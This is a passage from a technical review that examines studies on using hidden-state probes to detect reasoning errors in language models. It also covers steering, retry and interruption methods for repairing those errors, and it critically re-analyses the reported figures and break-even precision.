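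A live controller would have an even harder task. The smaller model's probe used finished chains, and even the length rule depends on where the chain ends. The definition of a fatal step uses B(t), which also depends on what the model writes after step t. If the same beginning can lead to either a recovery or a dead end, no detector can predict from the beginning alone which will happen.

Sampling can find the fatal step without a probe. A search through the stored continuations came within two steps of it in 80.4% of chains, after checking an average of 6.6 points per chain. This figure is inflated because the same continuations defined the labels. Without stored continuations, the search would have to generate four or more at each point, or at least 26 per chain on average, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

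### A favourable case: errors in addition

Probes do much better when the mistake is a wrong sum. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B to add two three-digit numbers. They read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result, and tried to recover both the hundreds digit it was about to write and the correct one. Nearly all the model's errors affected the hundreds digit.

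One of their probes projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads off an angle θ, because the ten digits lie roughly on a circle:

digit = 10 × θ / 2π

An angle of 108 degrees, for example, gives 3. In the last layers, such probes recovered each of the two digits, the correct one and the one the model was about to write, about nine times out of ten. For 327 + 471, the correct hundreds digit is 7, so the detector signals an error if the probes output 7 as the correct digit and 8 as the model's. Most versions of the detector were more than 90% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

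To check whether the probe was adding the numbers itself, the researchers trained probes at layer 5, where the digits of both numbers were already easy to read. The digits of the correct sum became readable only in much later layers, which suggests that the probe relied on the model's own calculation. Sun and colleagues think this information is partial and noisy, and that the model sometimes fails to use it.

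Without further training, the detectors were also right about 85% of the time on steps from GSM8K word problems that involve only addition, with each step written as an equation. The correct examples in this test were always the first equation of a solution, while the errors could come later. A detector trained on word problems could have learned this difference, but these were trained on isolated sums. In ordinary prose, where the equations have no fixed format, the best accuracy fell to 72%.

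Errors are much rarer in practice than in these balanced tests. The model gets about 1% of three-digit additions wrong. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 8%.

The model also failed to fix most of the errors that the detector found. In the word problems, the detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the controller prompted the model to redo each calculation. With the best wording of the prompt, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. The digit probes could have suggested the correct hundreds digit, but the controller didn't pass this on to the model.

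### Why a flawed plan is harder to detect

A sum has one correct result, which depends only on numbers already in the text, and the model writes its answer at a known place. The detector can therefore compare the digit the model wrote with the correct one. A plan has no such place to check, and whether it is wrong may depend on the steps that follow.

In the notebook problem, a model might divide the cost before subtracting the discount (102 ÷ 3 = 34). It still gets the correct answer if it then divides the discount too, because 34 − 5 = 29. If it subtracts the whole discount from each share, it gets 34 − 15 = 19. The arithmetic in that wrong solution is correct, so an arithmetic detector would find no error, and the hidden state after the division may not yet show whether the model will divide the discount.

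Some of the difficulty comes from choosing the fatal step as the target. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked instead for the first step that a dataset marks as incorrect. Their detector uses the geometry of the hidden states, and they report that it consistently beat a linear probe and detectors based on token probabilities or attention. A length rule would be another useful baseline. An incorrect step is easier to define than a fatal one, but it is a less reliable reason to interrupt because the model may correct the error itself.

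### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Some failures may have no single wrong step for a probe to detect. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes committed failure, in which the model settles on a wrong path early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles. The study examined token probabilities rather than hidden states. It covered mathematics, science and programming, with models ranging from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

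They computed measures of uncertainty over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and over the whole chain, and trained a separate classifier to predict failure from each stretch. If some early stretch predicts failure better than the whole chain, they call the end of the best stretch the commitment point. After that point, the model may be confidently following a wrong path, so including later tokens makes the prediction worse. If the whole chain predicts best, they call the failure persistent uncertainty.

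The researchers classed 14 of the 23 combinations of model and test set as committed and nine as persistent. In the committed group, the early stretch raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, by only 0.013 on average. The researchers count the positive difference in all 14 committed cases as support for their theory, but they had partly defined the group by a positive difference, so this result was guaranteed. Choosing the best of several early stretches also favours early prediction.

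A step-level detector could in principle catch a committed failure if it fired around the time the model chose the wrong path. A detector based on uncertainty might stop firing soon afterwards. When uncertainty persists, there is no single moment to catch, so a controller would do better to track the whole chain, then either stop it or sample several answers and take a vote. However, the classification describes a model's failures across a whole test set, so it doesn't show which kind is occurring in a particular chain.

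A model can choose a bad approach early and remain able to abandon it for a long time, so early commitment is compatible with the late fatal steps that Subhnil and colleagues found. The best time for a controller to intervene would be between the early choice and the fatal step, before recovery becomes unlikely.

### Problem difficulty

A probe can predict failure from the problem's difficulty alone, without any information about the reasoning. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A probe that detects only which problem is being attempted gives every attempt at the hard one the same high failure score and every attempt at the easy one the same low score. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the success has the higher score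 in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Among attempts at the same problem, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) observes that probes can detect a problem's difficulty from hidden states, but most studies that use hidden states to predict outcomes don't control for it. Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong chains on the same problem, as Yuan and colleagues did for 50 problems.

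When there is only one chain per problem, researchers can at least compare the probe with a prediction made from information available before the reasoning began. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. A baseline that included the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.709. Adding hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.758, so most of the predictive power was available before the model wrote anything.

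The lack of such a baseline matters for *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026), a study of very early warnings. The researchers ran the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 AIME problems and tried to predict whether it would finish thinking within 10,000 tokens, not whether a step was wrong. In their first run, the model finished on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right, but only 11.5% of the others.

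A linear probe at token 50 had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a baseline that used the entropy of the token probabilities and repetition in the text. In a separate comparison of all layers at token 150, the best layer reached 0.608. Across nine positions from token 50 to token 300, the probe beat the baseline by an average of 0.035, which could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that a useful system would need much better predictions.

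AIME problems generally get harder from number 1 to number 15. In the first run, the model did not finish 41 of the 59 problems numbered 11 to 15. A rule that predicted failure only for all 59 of these problems would have caught 41 of the 87 unfinished chains and wrongly flagged 18 of the 113 finished ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.66, higher than the probe's, although the probe's results come from a second run.

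The second run also shows that the outcomes are unstable. The settings were the same, and the model always took its most probable token, but it finished on 124 problems instead of 113. At least 11 outcomes changed, perhaps because of tiny numerical differences, and no probe could have predicted those changes from the problem.

### Position in the chain

If the eighth of ten steps is wrong, scoring each step by its position ranks the wrong step above seven of the nine others, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A hidden-state probe can produce the same ranking if it detects roughly how far the reasoning has progressed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, position alone identified fatal steps with an AUROC of 0.74. A score based on each hidden state's distance from those of correct solutions to the same problem reached only 0.56.

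Subhnil and colleagues first compared the step with the fatal error to all the other steps in its chain. For the larger model, the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at the fatal step. To control for position, they then compared the fatal step only with steps no further from it than 15% of the chain's length, and the difference shrank to 0.5 points. For the smaller model, it shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

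### Clues already in the text

Suppose 60 of 100 failed chains contain a phrase such as "I might be wrong", but only 20 of 100 successful ones do. Checking for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.70. A probe on a later hidden state can detect the same phrase, and its score may then look like evidence of hidden knowledge.

To control for this, researchers can train a text classifier on exactly the words the model has written when the probe is read, and credit the probe only with what it adds. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens, slightly below the 0.770 of a small language model fine-tuned to judge the text. The researchers used only chains that had not yet stated an answer, so neither method could judge the answer itself. Thoria and colleagues similarly discarded everything after the marker for the final answer.

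If the text classifier does as well as the probe, a controller can use the classifier instead. The controller would then work even with commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable, as long as it can read their reasoning.

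## The hidden-error experiments: detection without repair

Yuan and colleagues found that a probe predicted wrong answers far better than a simple text classifier did. They then tried four ways of using the probe's signal to raise accuracy, but none helped much. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reveals errors but provides no way to correct them. Other researchers have since reported results for and against this conclusion.

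### What the probe found

The models solved MATH-500 problems in numbered steps, and the probe read the hidden state at the last token of each finished chain. On 200 held-out problems, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.956, close to the 0.953 from cross-validation. For the four other models tested this way, it ranged from 0.724 to 0.852, with 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 0.95 in the paper's abstract therefore reflects the best of the five models and isn't typical of them.

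The probe for the 72-billion-parameter model reached 0.977 in cross-validation, but that model solved only 33% of the problems, against 62% for the 7-billion one. A limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens per solution may explain both the high probe score and the low solve rate. If the larger model often hit the limit before giving an answer, its unfinished solutions would count as wrong, and the probe could recognize them from the last hidden state. The paper does not report how many solutions hit the limit.

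Yuan and colleagues also asked the 3-billion model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. The model failed a problem about how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5. The probe's estimated probability of failure was 0.932. The model expressed no doubt, but anyone who reads the chain can see the error.

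At the end of the first step, the probe's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on word counts from that step, with rare words given more weight. Yuan and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the model conceals its errors. But word counts cannot show whether a calculation is correct. The classifier also used only the first step, while the hidden state carries information about the question too, so the probe may have detected that the problem was hard. The 0.787 comes from only 89 chains, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840.

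### Choosing among several attempts

In the first use of the signal, the model writes N solutions to a problem, and the controller keeps the one with the lowest failure score. The controller does not change the hidden states. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| How the controller chooses | 3B, N = 3 | 3B, N = 12 | 7B, N = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59 | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest failure score | 58 | 62 | 70 |
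| Majority vote | 63 | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 73 | 88 | 91 |

At least one of the 12 attempts was right for about nine in ten problems, so choosing well among the attempts could have helped a lot. The probe did much worse than a majority vote, which needs no hidden states.

A separate test by Yuan and colleagues suggests why. They sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared the scores of right and wrong chains on the same problem. They report a Cohen's d (the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread) of 0.55 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.63 for the 7-billion, 0.13 for a 14-billion and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table.

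If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d converts to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A d of 0.55 gives 0.65, and the full range in the table gives 0.54 to 0.69. So a probe that separates right from wrong chains almost perfectly across different problems would pick the right one from a pair on the same problem only about 65% of the time, and choosing among attempts depends on telling apart chains on the same problem.

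### Asking the model to try again

For the second repair, the controller asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for one model and from 70% to 67% for the other. The paper's text attributes this drop to retrying the answers the probe flagged, but the table reports it for retrying every answer. When the probe chose between the original and revised answers, accuracy did not change.

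A perfect detector, which triggered a retry only for wrong answers, added just 1 point, which shows how little these models could repair. Per 100 problems, the 3-billion-parameter model got 40 wrong and fixed one of them. Retrying everything reduced the number of correct answers by three, so it must have spoiled about four of the 60 that were right. At these rates, retrying raises accuracy only if at least 73% of the flagged answers are wrong, and it can add at most 1 point. However, the published prompt is neutral, so even with the perfect detector the model received no indication that its answer was wrong or where the error was.

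### Changing the hidden states

The third repair was activation steering, which subtracts α times the hidden state's component along the probe's error direction. At α = 8, the strongest setting, this reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The 3-billion-parameter model gained at most 3 points and lost 6 at α = 8. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest gain was 4 points, at α = 8.

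Strong settings are a poor test of the idea because they also reverse negative components. A hidden state with a component of −1, pointing away from error, ends up at +7, pointing toward it. The sample code in the appendix also applies the probe's weights to raw hidden states, although the probe learned them on rescaled states. Unless the full code converts the weights, the controller steered along a different direction from the one the probe uses. Yuan and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions.

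The fourth repair, activation patching, used problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It copied hidden states from a correct chain into a new attempt, either replacing the attempt's own states or blending the two sets. The same table includes a milder change, subtracting only the error direction. Accuracy is in percent.

| Change to the hidden states | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
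| Replace with states from a correct chain | 35 | 33 |
| Blend in 30% of the correct states | 52 | 20 |
| Blend in 50% of the correct states | 0 | 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61 | 47 |

Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 33% to 47%. The abstract omits this result and describes all four interventions as failures. But the gain is weak evidence. All the figures for this model are multiples of one fifteenth, so the increase may be from five successes to seven in 15 attempts.

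### Diagnostic or causal

A signal is causal if changing it changes how often the model fails. Two of the four experiments cannot test whether the signal is causal, because neither choosing among finished answers nor asking for a revision changes it. They show that the probe is bad at ranking attempts and that the models are bad at revising.

Patching changes far more in the hidden states than the error signal. Two chains on the same problem use different words, so their hidden states at any given token represent different content. Mixing them would probably produce nonsense whether or not the error signal was causal. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patched states don't fit the surrounding computation, yet they call the patching result the strongest evidence for their conclusion.

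The subtraction experiments had small, mostly positive effects. Adding the error direction to sound reasoning would have tested whether it made mistakes more common. The results support only the conclusion that these methods did not use this signal to reliably repair errors in two small models.

The paper also concludes that RL does not close the gap between detecting and correcting errors, but the only reasoning model in the study is a distilled 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples, not with RL. The researchers report that a probe can predict this model's failures with an AUROC of 0.852, but they report no repair attempts on it. On problems the model sometimes solved, its wrong chains even had slightly lower failure scores than its right ones, though chance could explain the difference.

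### Fixed steering on medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran a larger test of steering on 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Liu focused on wrong reasoning chains for questions the model got right in at least six of ten attempts. These should be the easiest failures to repair, because the model usually finds the answer.

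A linear probe distinguished these failures from other wrong chains with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Another probe separated them from correct chains with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering, which adds the same vector to the hidden states whatever the model is writing. The versions differed in vector, layer and strength. The table shows some of these versions and two other kinds of edit.

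| Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add a vector for the specific kind of failure | −0.2 points |
| Add a vector shared by all kinds of failure | −12.1 points |
| Remove the direction of these failures | −3.6 points |
| Remove a random direction, average of ten | +0.3 points |
| Apply a small trained network | +2.8 points |

The software was working, since the same method successfully steered the model's refusals. Steering also changed between 38% and 56% of the medical answers in three versions that Liu examined closely, but the changes weren't improvements. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same null result with nine versions, and so did a set of science questions.

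Liu's explanation is that the failure signal is entangled with the computation that produces right answers. About 88% of the vector for a given kind of failure lies along a general direction between wrong and right answers, so pushing along it also disturbs sound reasoning. The refusal vector hardly overlaps with that direction. Liu accepts that it would fit equally well if the model needed the failure direction to reason correctly. Under either explanation, the direction affects the answers, so it is causal as well as diagnostic, but adding a fixed vector doesn't use it well.

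The trained network, which computes a different edit for each hidden state, supports this reading. It repaired 140 answers and spoiled 104. The result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.025), but it is one of many that Liu tested.

Choosing among attempts worked better here than it did for Yuan and colleagues. With ten attempts per question, the answer a probe scored highest was right 70.7% of the time, about 5 points more than a single attempt. A majority vote did better, at 72.7%.

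### A detector that is right half the time

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) used a probe to decide when to interrupt a chain of reasoning. The controller pauses the model and has it write several questions about its partial solution. The probe reads the hidden states before and after each question and predicts the chance of a correct answer. If any prediction is 0.6 or lower, the controller sends the most promising question to a teacher, usually another copy of the same model. The first model then rewrites the step with the teacher's answer in its context.

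The researchers evaluated the probe with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where 0 is perfect. The probe scored 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. If 85% of answers were right, predicting 0.85 every time would score 0.1275.

In the best version, the controller consulted the probe only at steps that a separate scoring model had rated weak. It intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases. The model's original majority answer was wrong in 51.4% of those 539, but intervening raised accuracy on them by only 0.22 points. When the controller consulted the probe at regular intervals instead, 29.7% of the flagged cases were wrong, and accuracy on them fell by 1.31 points.

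The net effect is small because larger gains and losses nearly cancel. Averaged over the groups that Luo and colleagues report, flagged cases gained about 7.4 points when the original answer was wrong and lost about 7.4 when it was right. The method therefore breaks even when half of the flagged answers are wrong, and the detector's precision was just above that. A perfect detector would have kept the gain and avoided the loss, so false alarms limited the method here as much as weak repairs did.

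At the extremes, where all five original attempts agreed, confidently right cases lost 13.8 points and confidently wrong ones gained 19.3. Some of this is a statistical effect, because a case with five right answers out of five can only get worse. But when the controller intervened at regular intervals without the probe, the changes were only −2.8 and +3.2, so the probe apparently selected cases whose answers were easy to change, for better or worse.

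### SHEAR

The strongest evidence that editing hidden states can improve reasoning comes from Ge, Liu and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?* Their system, SHEAR, uses one signal to set the strength of an edit and another to set its direction. They tested it on two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on QwQ-32B.

The first signal is a probe, a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the first token of each step and predicts whether the answer the model has reached so far matches the known one. Its AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.983, compared with 0.716 for a classifier using token probabilities. The researchers labelled a step correct only if the model had reached the right answer by then, so a sound step before that point counts as incorrect. The probe therefore detects whether the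 model has found the right answer rather than whether a step is wrong.

To find the editing direction v, they locate the step at which the answer settles, meaning that it is right in at least half of the steps that follow. They subtract the average hidden state of the later steps from the hidden state at that step, average the result over the training problems, and scale it to length one. During generation, SHEAR adds α v to the hidden state at the start of each step. If the probe's score c is below a threshold τ, then

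α = −3 (τ − c) / τ

If the threshold were 0.2, for example, a score of 0.05 would give α = −2.25. Very high scores give a positive α of at most 0.01, and scores in the middle produce no edit. SHEAR enlarges the edit up to threefold when recent scores fluctuate. The strong edits are therefore all negative, and they push the hidden state towards the hidden states of steps after the answer has settled.

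The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion model. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.2 | 89.8 | 85.0 |
| Probe with a random direction | 91.2 | 92.4 | 87.5 |
| Direction v at constant strength, no probe | 90.5 | 92.2 | 87.5 |
| Full SHEAR | 95.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Reversing the direction cut accuracy on GSM8K to 0.7%. This shows that pushing the wrong way can badly damage the model's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the opposite push repairs anything. The random direction is a better control. It produced more than half of SHEAR's gain on MATH-500 and about a third on GSM8K, so some of the benefit comes simply from disturbing the model. The version without the probe is a less useful control because it made every edit positive, whereas SHEAR's strong edits are negative.

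Another doubt is that, on AIME25, SHEAR may have recovered only the accuracy the model loses by always choosing the most probable token. Ge and colleagues used this method for their main results, in which the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% and SHEAR scored 43.3%. For the same original model, Lee and colleagues reported 39.3% in their tests of STARS, and Dong and colleagues reported 43.3%.

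Ge and colleagues also averaged results over ten runs with random sampling. SHEAR beat the best rival method by a statistically significant margin in 13 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, including by 3.8 points on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter model. These averages are better evidence, although they do not give the original model's accuracy under sampling. For QwQ-32B, the gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 were only about 1 point, since the model already solved about 95% of those problems.

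### VerifySteer

VerifySteer also edits hidden states, but in a model that checks solutions written by other models. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that such a verifier tends to be too lenient or too strict. The verifier writes one paragraph about each step of the solution, and they suspected that it already leans towards accepting or rejecting the step before it starts writing.

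They therefore collected hidden states at the blank line before each paragraph. A "strict" vector is the average state before correct rejections minus the average before false acceptances. A "lenient" vector is the average state before correct acceptances minus the average before false rejections. With Qwen3-8B, the best setting of the strict vector cut false acceptances by 33.3%, and the best setting of the lenient vector cut false rejections by 56.5%.

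In one solution, a step simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The verifier at first accepted the step. With the strict vector, it worked out that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave the correct result, x + 59. Steering therefore changed the verdict and also led the model to do a calculation it had skipped.

Applying one vector everywhere reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Before the verifier starts writing, VerifySteer therefore uses a probe to predict whether the whole solution is correct. It applies the strict vector if the solution looks wrong, the lenient one if it looks right, and neither if the probe is unsure. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction.

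F1 here is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy at locating the first error in wrong ones. On ProcessBench, VerifySteer raised F1 from 25.1 to 29.7 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 69.9 to 72.3 for Qwen3-8B. A vote among four verifications gave the larger model an F1 of 72.2 but took about four times the computation. On a harder set of competition problems, the F1 of a 20-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned as a verifier rose from 41.5 to 51.1. It still located only 37.3% of the errors, up from 28.5%.

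### Why the results differ

Yuan and colleagues subtracted the direction their probe uses. SHEAR instead edits along a direction v and uses its probe only to set the size and sign of the edit. The direction v is almost at right angles to the one the probe is most sensitive to. The cosine between them is about −0.02, no larger in magnitude than expected for two random directions in 3,584 dimensions. A probe's score can therefore help decide when to steer even if its direction is useless for steering.

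But timing alone doesn't explain the successes. Liu also tried steering only when a probe triggered it, on 300 questions, and found no significant improvement. The length of the reasoning may matter more. Liu's models wrote at most 600 tokens, whereas SHEAR edits reasoning models that write long chains and often revise their answers, so a small change can affect many later steps.

Steering is easier in VerifySteer's task because strictness is a general tendency, like refusal, and making a model stricter does not require supplying the right answer. Zhou and colleagues improved error detection but did not test whether the model that wrote the solution could then correct the errors. Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their critique vector, which helped models locate errors more consistently than it helped them solve ordinary problems.

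None of these studies tried trained trigger tokens. Yuan and colleagues list fine-tuning on the probe's signal and RL with feedback from it as untested, and suggest that closing the gap probably requires training. Their retry experiment comes closest to a trigger token, but the models had not been trained to respond to the retry prompt. NeuReasoner trains that response, so its gains do not contradict their results. A direct test would fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on flawed chains with corrections, then compare retries triggered by the probe, by a perfect detector and at random.

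## The injected-doubt experiments: what a false alarm costs

Dong and colleagues do not report what their trigger tokens do after a sound step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured this for a simpler interruption, a low confidence rating inserted into the model's own solution. The rating helped the models recover after an error, but it also made them abandon correct reasoning after a sound step. We can use these two effects to calculate how precise a detector has to be before its interruptions do more good than harm.

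### Stated confidence at the first error

Theron tested four non-reasoning models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. After each step, they wrote their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct, both as percentages.

The analysis covers only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. This left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty attempt, using the reference solution and a copy of the attempt without the percentages. In a check on 100 faulty solutions from ProcessBench, it chose the step that people had marked in 85 cases and came within one step in 94.

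The models' stated confidence hardly changed when an error occurred. At the first error, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other three models had such drops at no more than 1.6% of errors.

When Theron compared only steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561. The step number alone reached 0.69 to 0.74, mostly because the labels count every step after the first error as off track.

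The models also failed to combine small doubts about individual steps into a larger doubt about the whole solution. At the first error, Qwen's confidence in the whole solution was on average 9.2 points higher than its step ratings implied.

These results concern only what the models write about their confidence. Theron did not test hidden states or token probabilities, which might have revealed more.

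### Doubt inserted at the error

For the main experiment, Theron cut faulty solutions right after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages and let the model continue eight times. Each model had 80 faulty beginnings except Phi-4, which had 25. One version instead kept the model's own percentages and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the number of the wrong step.

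In some runs, the prompt also included a rule to re-examine earlier steps if the model's confidence in the solution was below 50%. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Text after the wrong step | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own percentages | 21.4 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 21.2 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 25.9 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 23.0 |
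| 10% | 27.5 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| "Wait" sentence | 37.0 | 35.2 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 10%, with the rule | 38.0 | 32.5 | 9.4 | 38.5 |
| "Wait" sentence, with the rule | 39.1 | 33.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 |

Without the rule, models corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors when given a 10% rating than when given a 95% rating. Both ratings have the same format, so the models were responding to the number and not just to a change in the text. The largest gain, for Phi-4, is the least certain because it comes from so few beginnings.

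The "Wait" sentence did better than the 10% rating in every model. When the prompt included the rule, the difference shrank to between 1 and 5 points. Explaining in the prompt what a rating means can therefore give it much of the effect of an explicit warning, without fine-tuning.

However, the rating controls Qwen's behavior only imprecisely. The rule applies only to ratings below 50%, but Qwen reconsidered its work in 49.4% of continuations with a rating of exactly 50%, slightly more than with a rating of 10%. Theron measured reconsideration by searching for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate".

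Getting the models to reconsider was much easier than getting them to correct the error. With the rule and a 10% rating, Llama reconsidered in 92.3% of continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%.

Qwen recovered in 21.4% of cases with its own percentages, although it used words of reconsideration in only 1.4%. Some of these recoveries may be silent corrections like those Jia and Mu observed. In others, Claude may have marked a step before the real error, so Qwen continued from sound reasoning.

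### Doubt inserted at a sound step

Theron then cut solutions that contained no error at similar points and inserted the same ratings. Each model had between 18 and 63 of these correct partial solutions. The table shows the percentage of continuations that still reached the right answer.

| Rating after the sound step | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 93.8 |
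| 10% | 89.1 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 75.7 |
| 95%, with the rule | 89.8 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| 10%, with the rule | 84.0 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 81.2 |

Llama lost the most, 22.8 points with the rule in the prompt. Only Phi-4's loss with the rule is small enough to be due to chance, given the number of solutions.

The models reconsidered sound steps almost as often as faulty ones. With the rule and a 10% rating, Llama reconsidered 91.7% of the time after sound steps and 92.3% after errors, and Phi-4 reconsidered 83.5% of the time in both cases. A low rating therefore fairly reliably makes these two models reconsider, but they do not seem to check whether the doubt is justified, so they will usually act on a false alarm from the detector.

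Theron did not test the "Wait" sentence after sound steps, so these experiments don't show whether its larger gain outweighs the harm from false alarms. The sentence might do more damage than a low rating because it states outright that a particular step is wrong. When Piotrowski and colleagues used a similarly blunt prompt on every finished answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points.

### Break-even precision

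As with the revision of finished answers, interruptions raise accuracy only if enough of the alarms are right. If an interruption raises the chance of a right answer by G points after an error and lowers it by L points after a sound step, the detector's precision must be greater than

L / (G + L)

This threshold is the break-even precision. Without the rule, Llama gained 10.2 points after errors and lost 13.0 after sound steps, so its break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. At that precision, 56 of every 100 alarms follow errors and 44 follow sound steps. Interrupting after the errors adds about 5.7 correct answers, and interrupting after the sound steps loses about as many.

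| Break-even precision | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35.8% | 56.0% | 67.3% | 44.6% |
| With the rule | 27.7% | 58.9% | 81.4% | 20.5% |

A detector that is right half the time would help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral. Mistral needs the most precise detector because it corrects so few errors even when warned. The rule increases Mistral's losses and reduces its gains, so the detector would have to be even more precise.

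These thresholds are probably too low, because they compare the 10% rating with a 95% rating. In practice, not interrupting leaves the model's own percentages in place. Llama corrected 13.4% of errors with its own percentages, which reduces the gain from the 10% rating to 7.4 points and raises the break-even precision to about 64%. The same comparison raises Mistral's threshold without the rule from 67% to about 81%.

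The table may also understate the loss from interrupting after sound steps, because the 95% rating may itself have spoiled some sound solutions. Theron did not check this by testing sound beginnings with the model's own percentages. A 95% rating can cause doubt in a model whose ratings are normally near 100%. After errors, changing Phi-4's own ratings, which averaged 99.9%, to 95% raised its rate of reconsideration from 0.5% to 20.5%.

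Even a detector that finds errors almost perfectly can trigger harmful interruptions, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer despite an error. Goel and colleagues planted wrong results in short arithmetic chains. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were near chance at predicting which of the affected chains would end in a wrong answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

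When the controller had the model regenerate the previous step, it made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Sampling several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest failure score worked better. With Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, but these numbers are small and the method used about ten times as much computation. Theron's gain figures average over all the faulty beginnings, so they already account for errors that the model would have recovered from anyway.

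### False alarms over a whole chain

The break-even precision applies to a single alarm, but false alarms accumulate when a detector checks every step. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and an error at step 6, the chance of reaching the error without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the alarms are independent.

A false alarm does not always make the answer wrong, so Theron overstates the harm by treating the other 22.6% of chains as a loss of 22.6 points in accuracy. In Llama without the rule, a false alarm lowers accuracy by 13.0 points. If each of these chains had one false alarm, the loss would be 22.6% of 13.0, or about 2.9 points. Repeated false alarms could do more damage, but the experiments did not test them.

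Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the combined effect of all the alarms in a task. They studied agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching for information. After each action, a small critic model predicted whether the task would fail. If failure seemed likely, the controller either undid the action or added a warning to the agent's context, at most three times per task.

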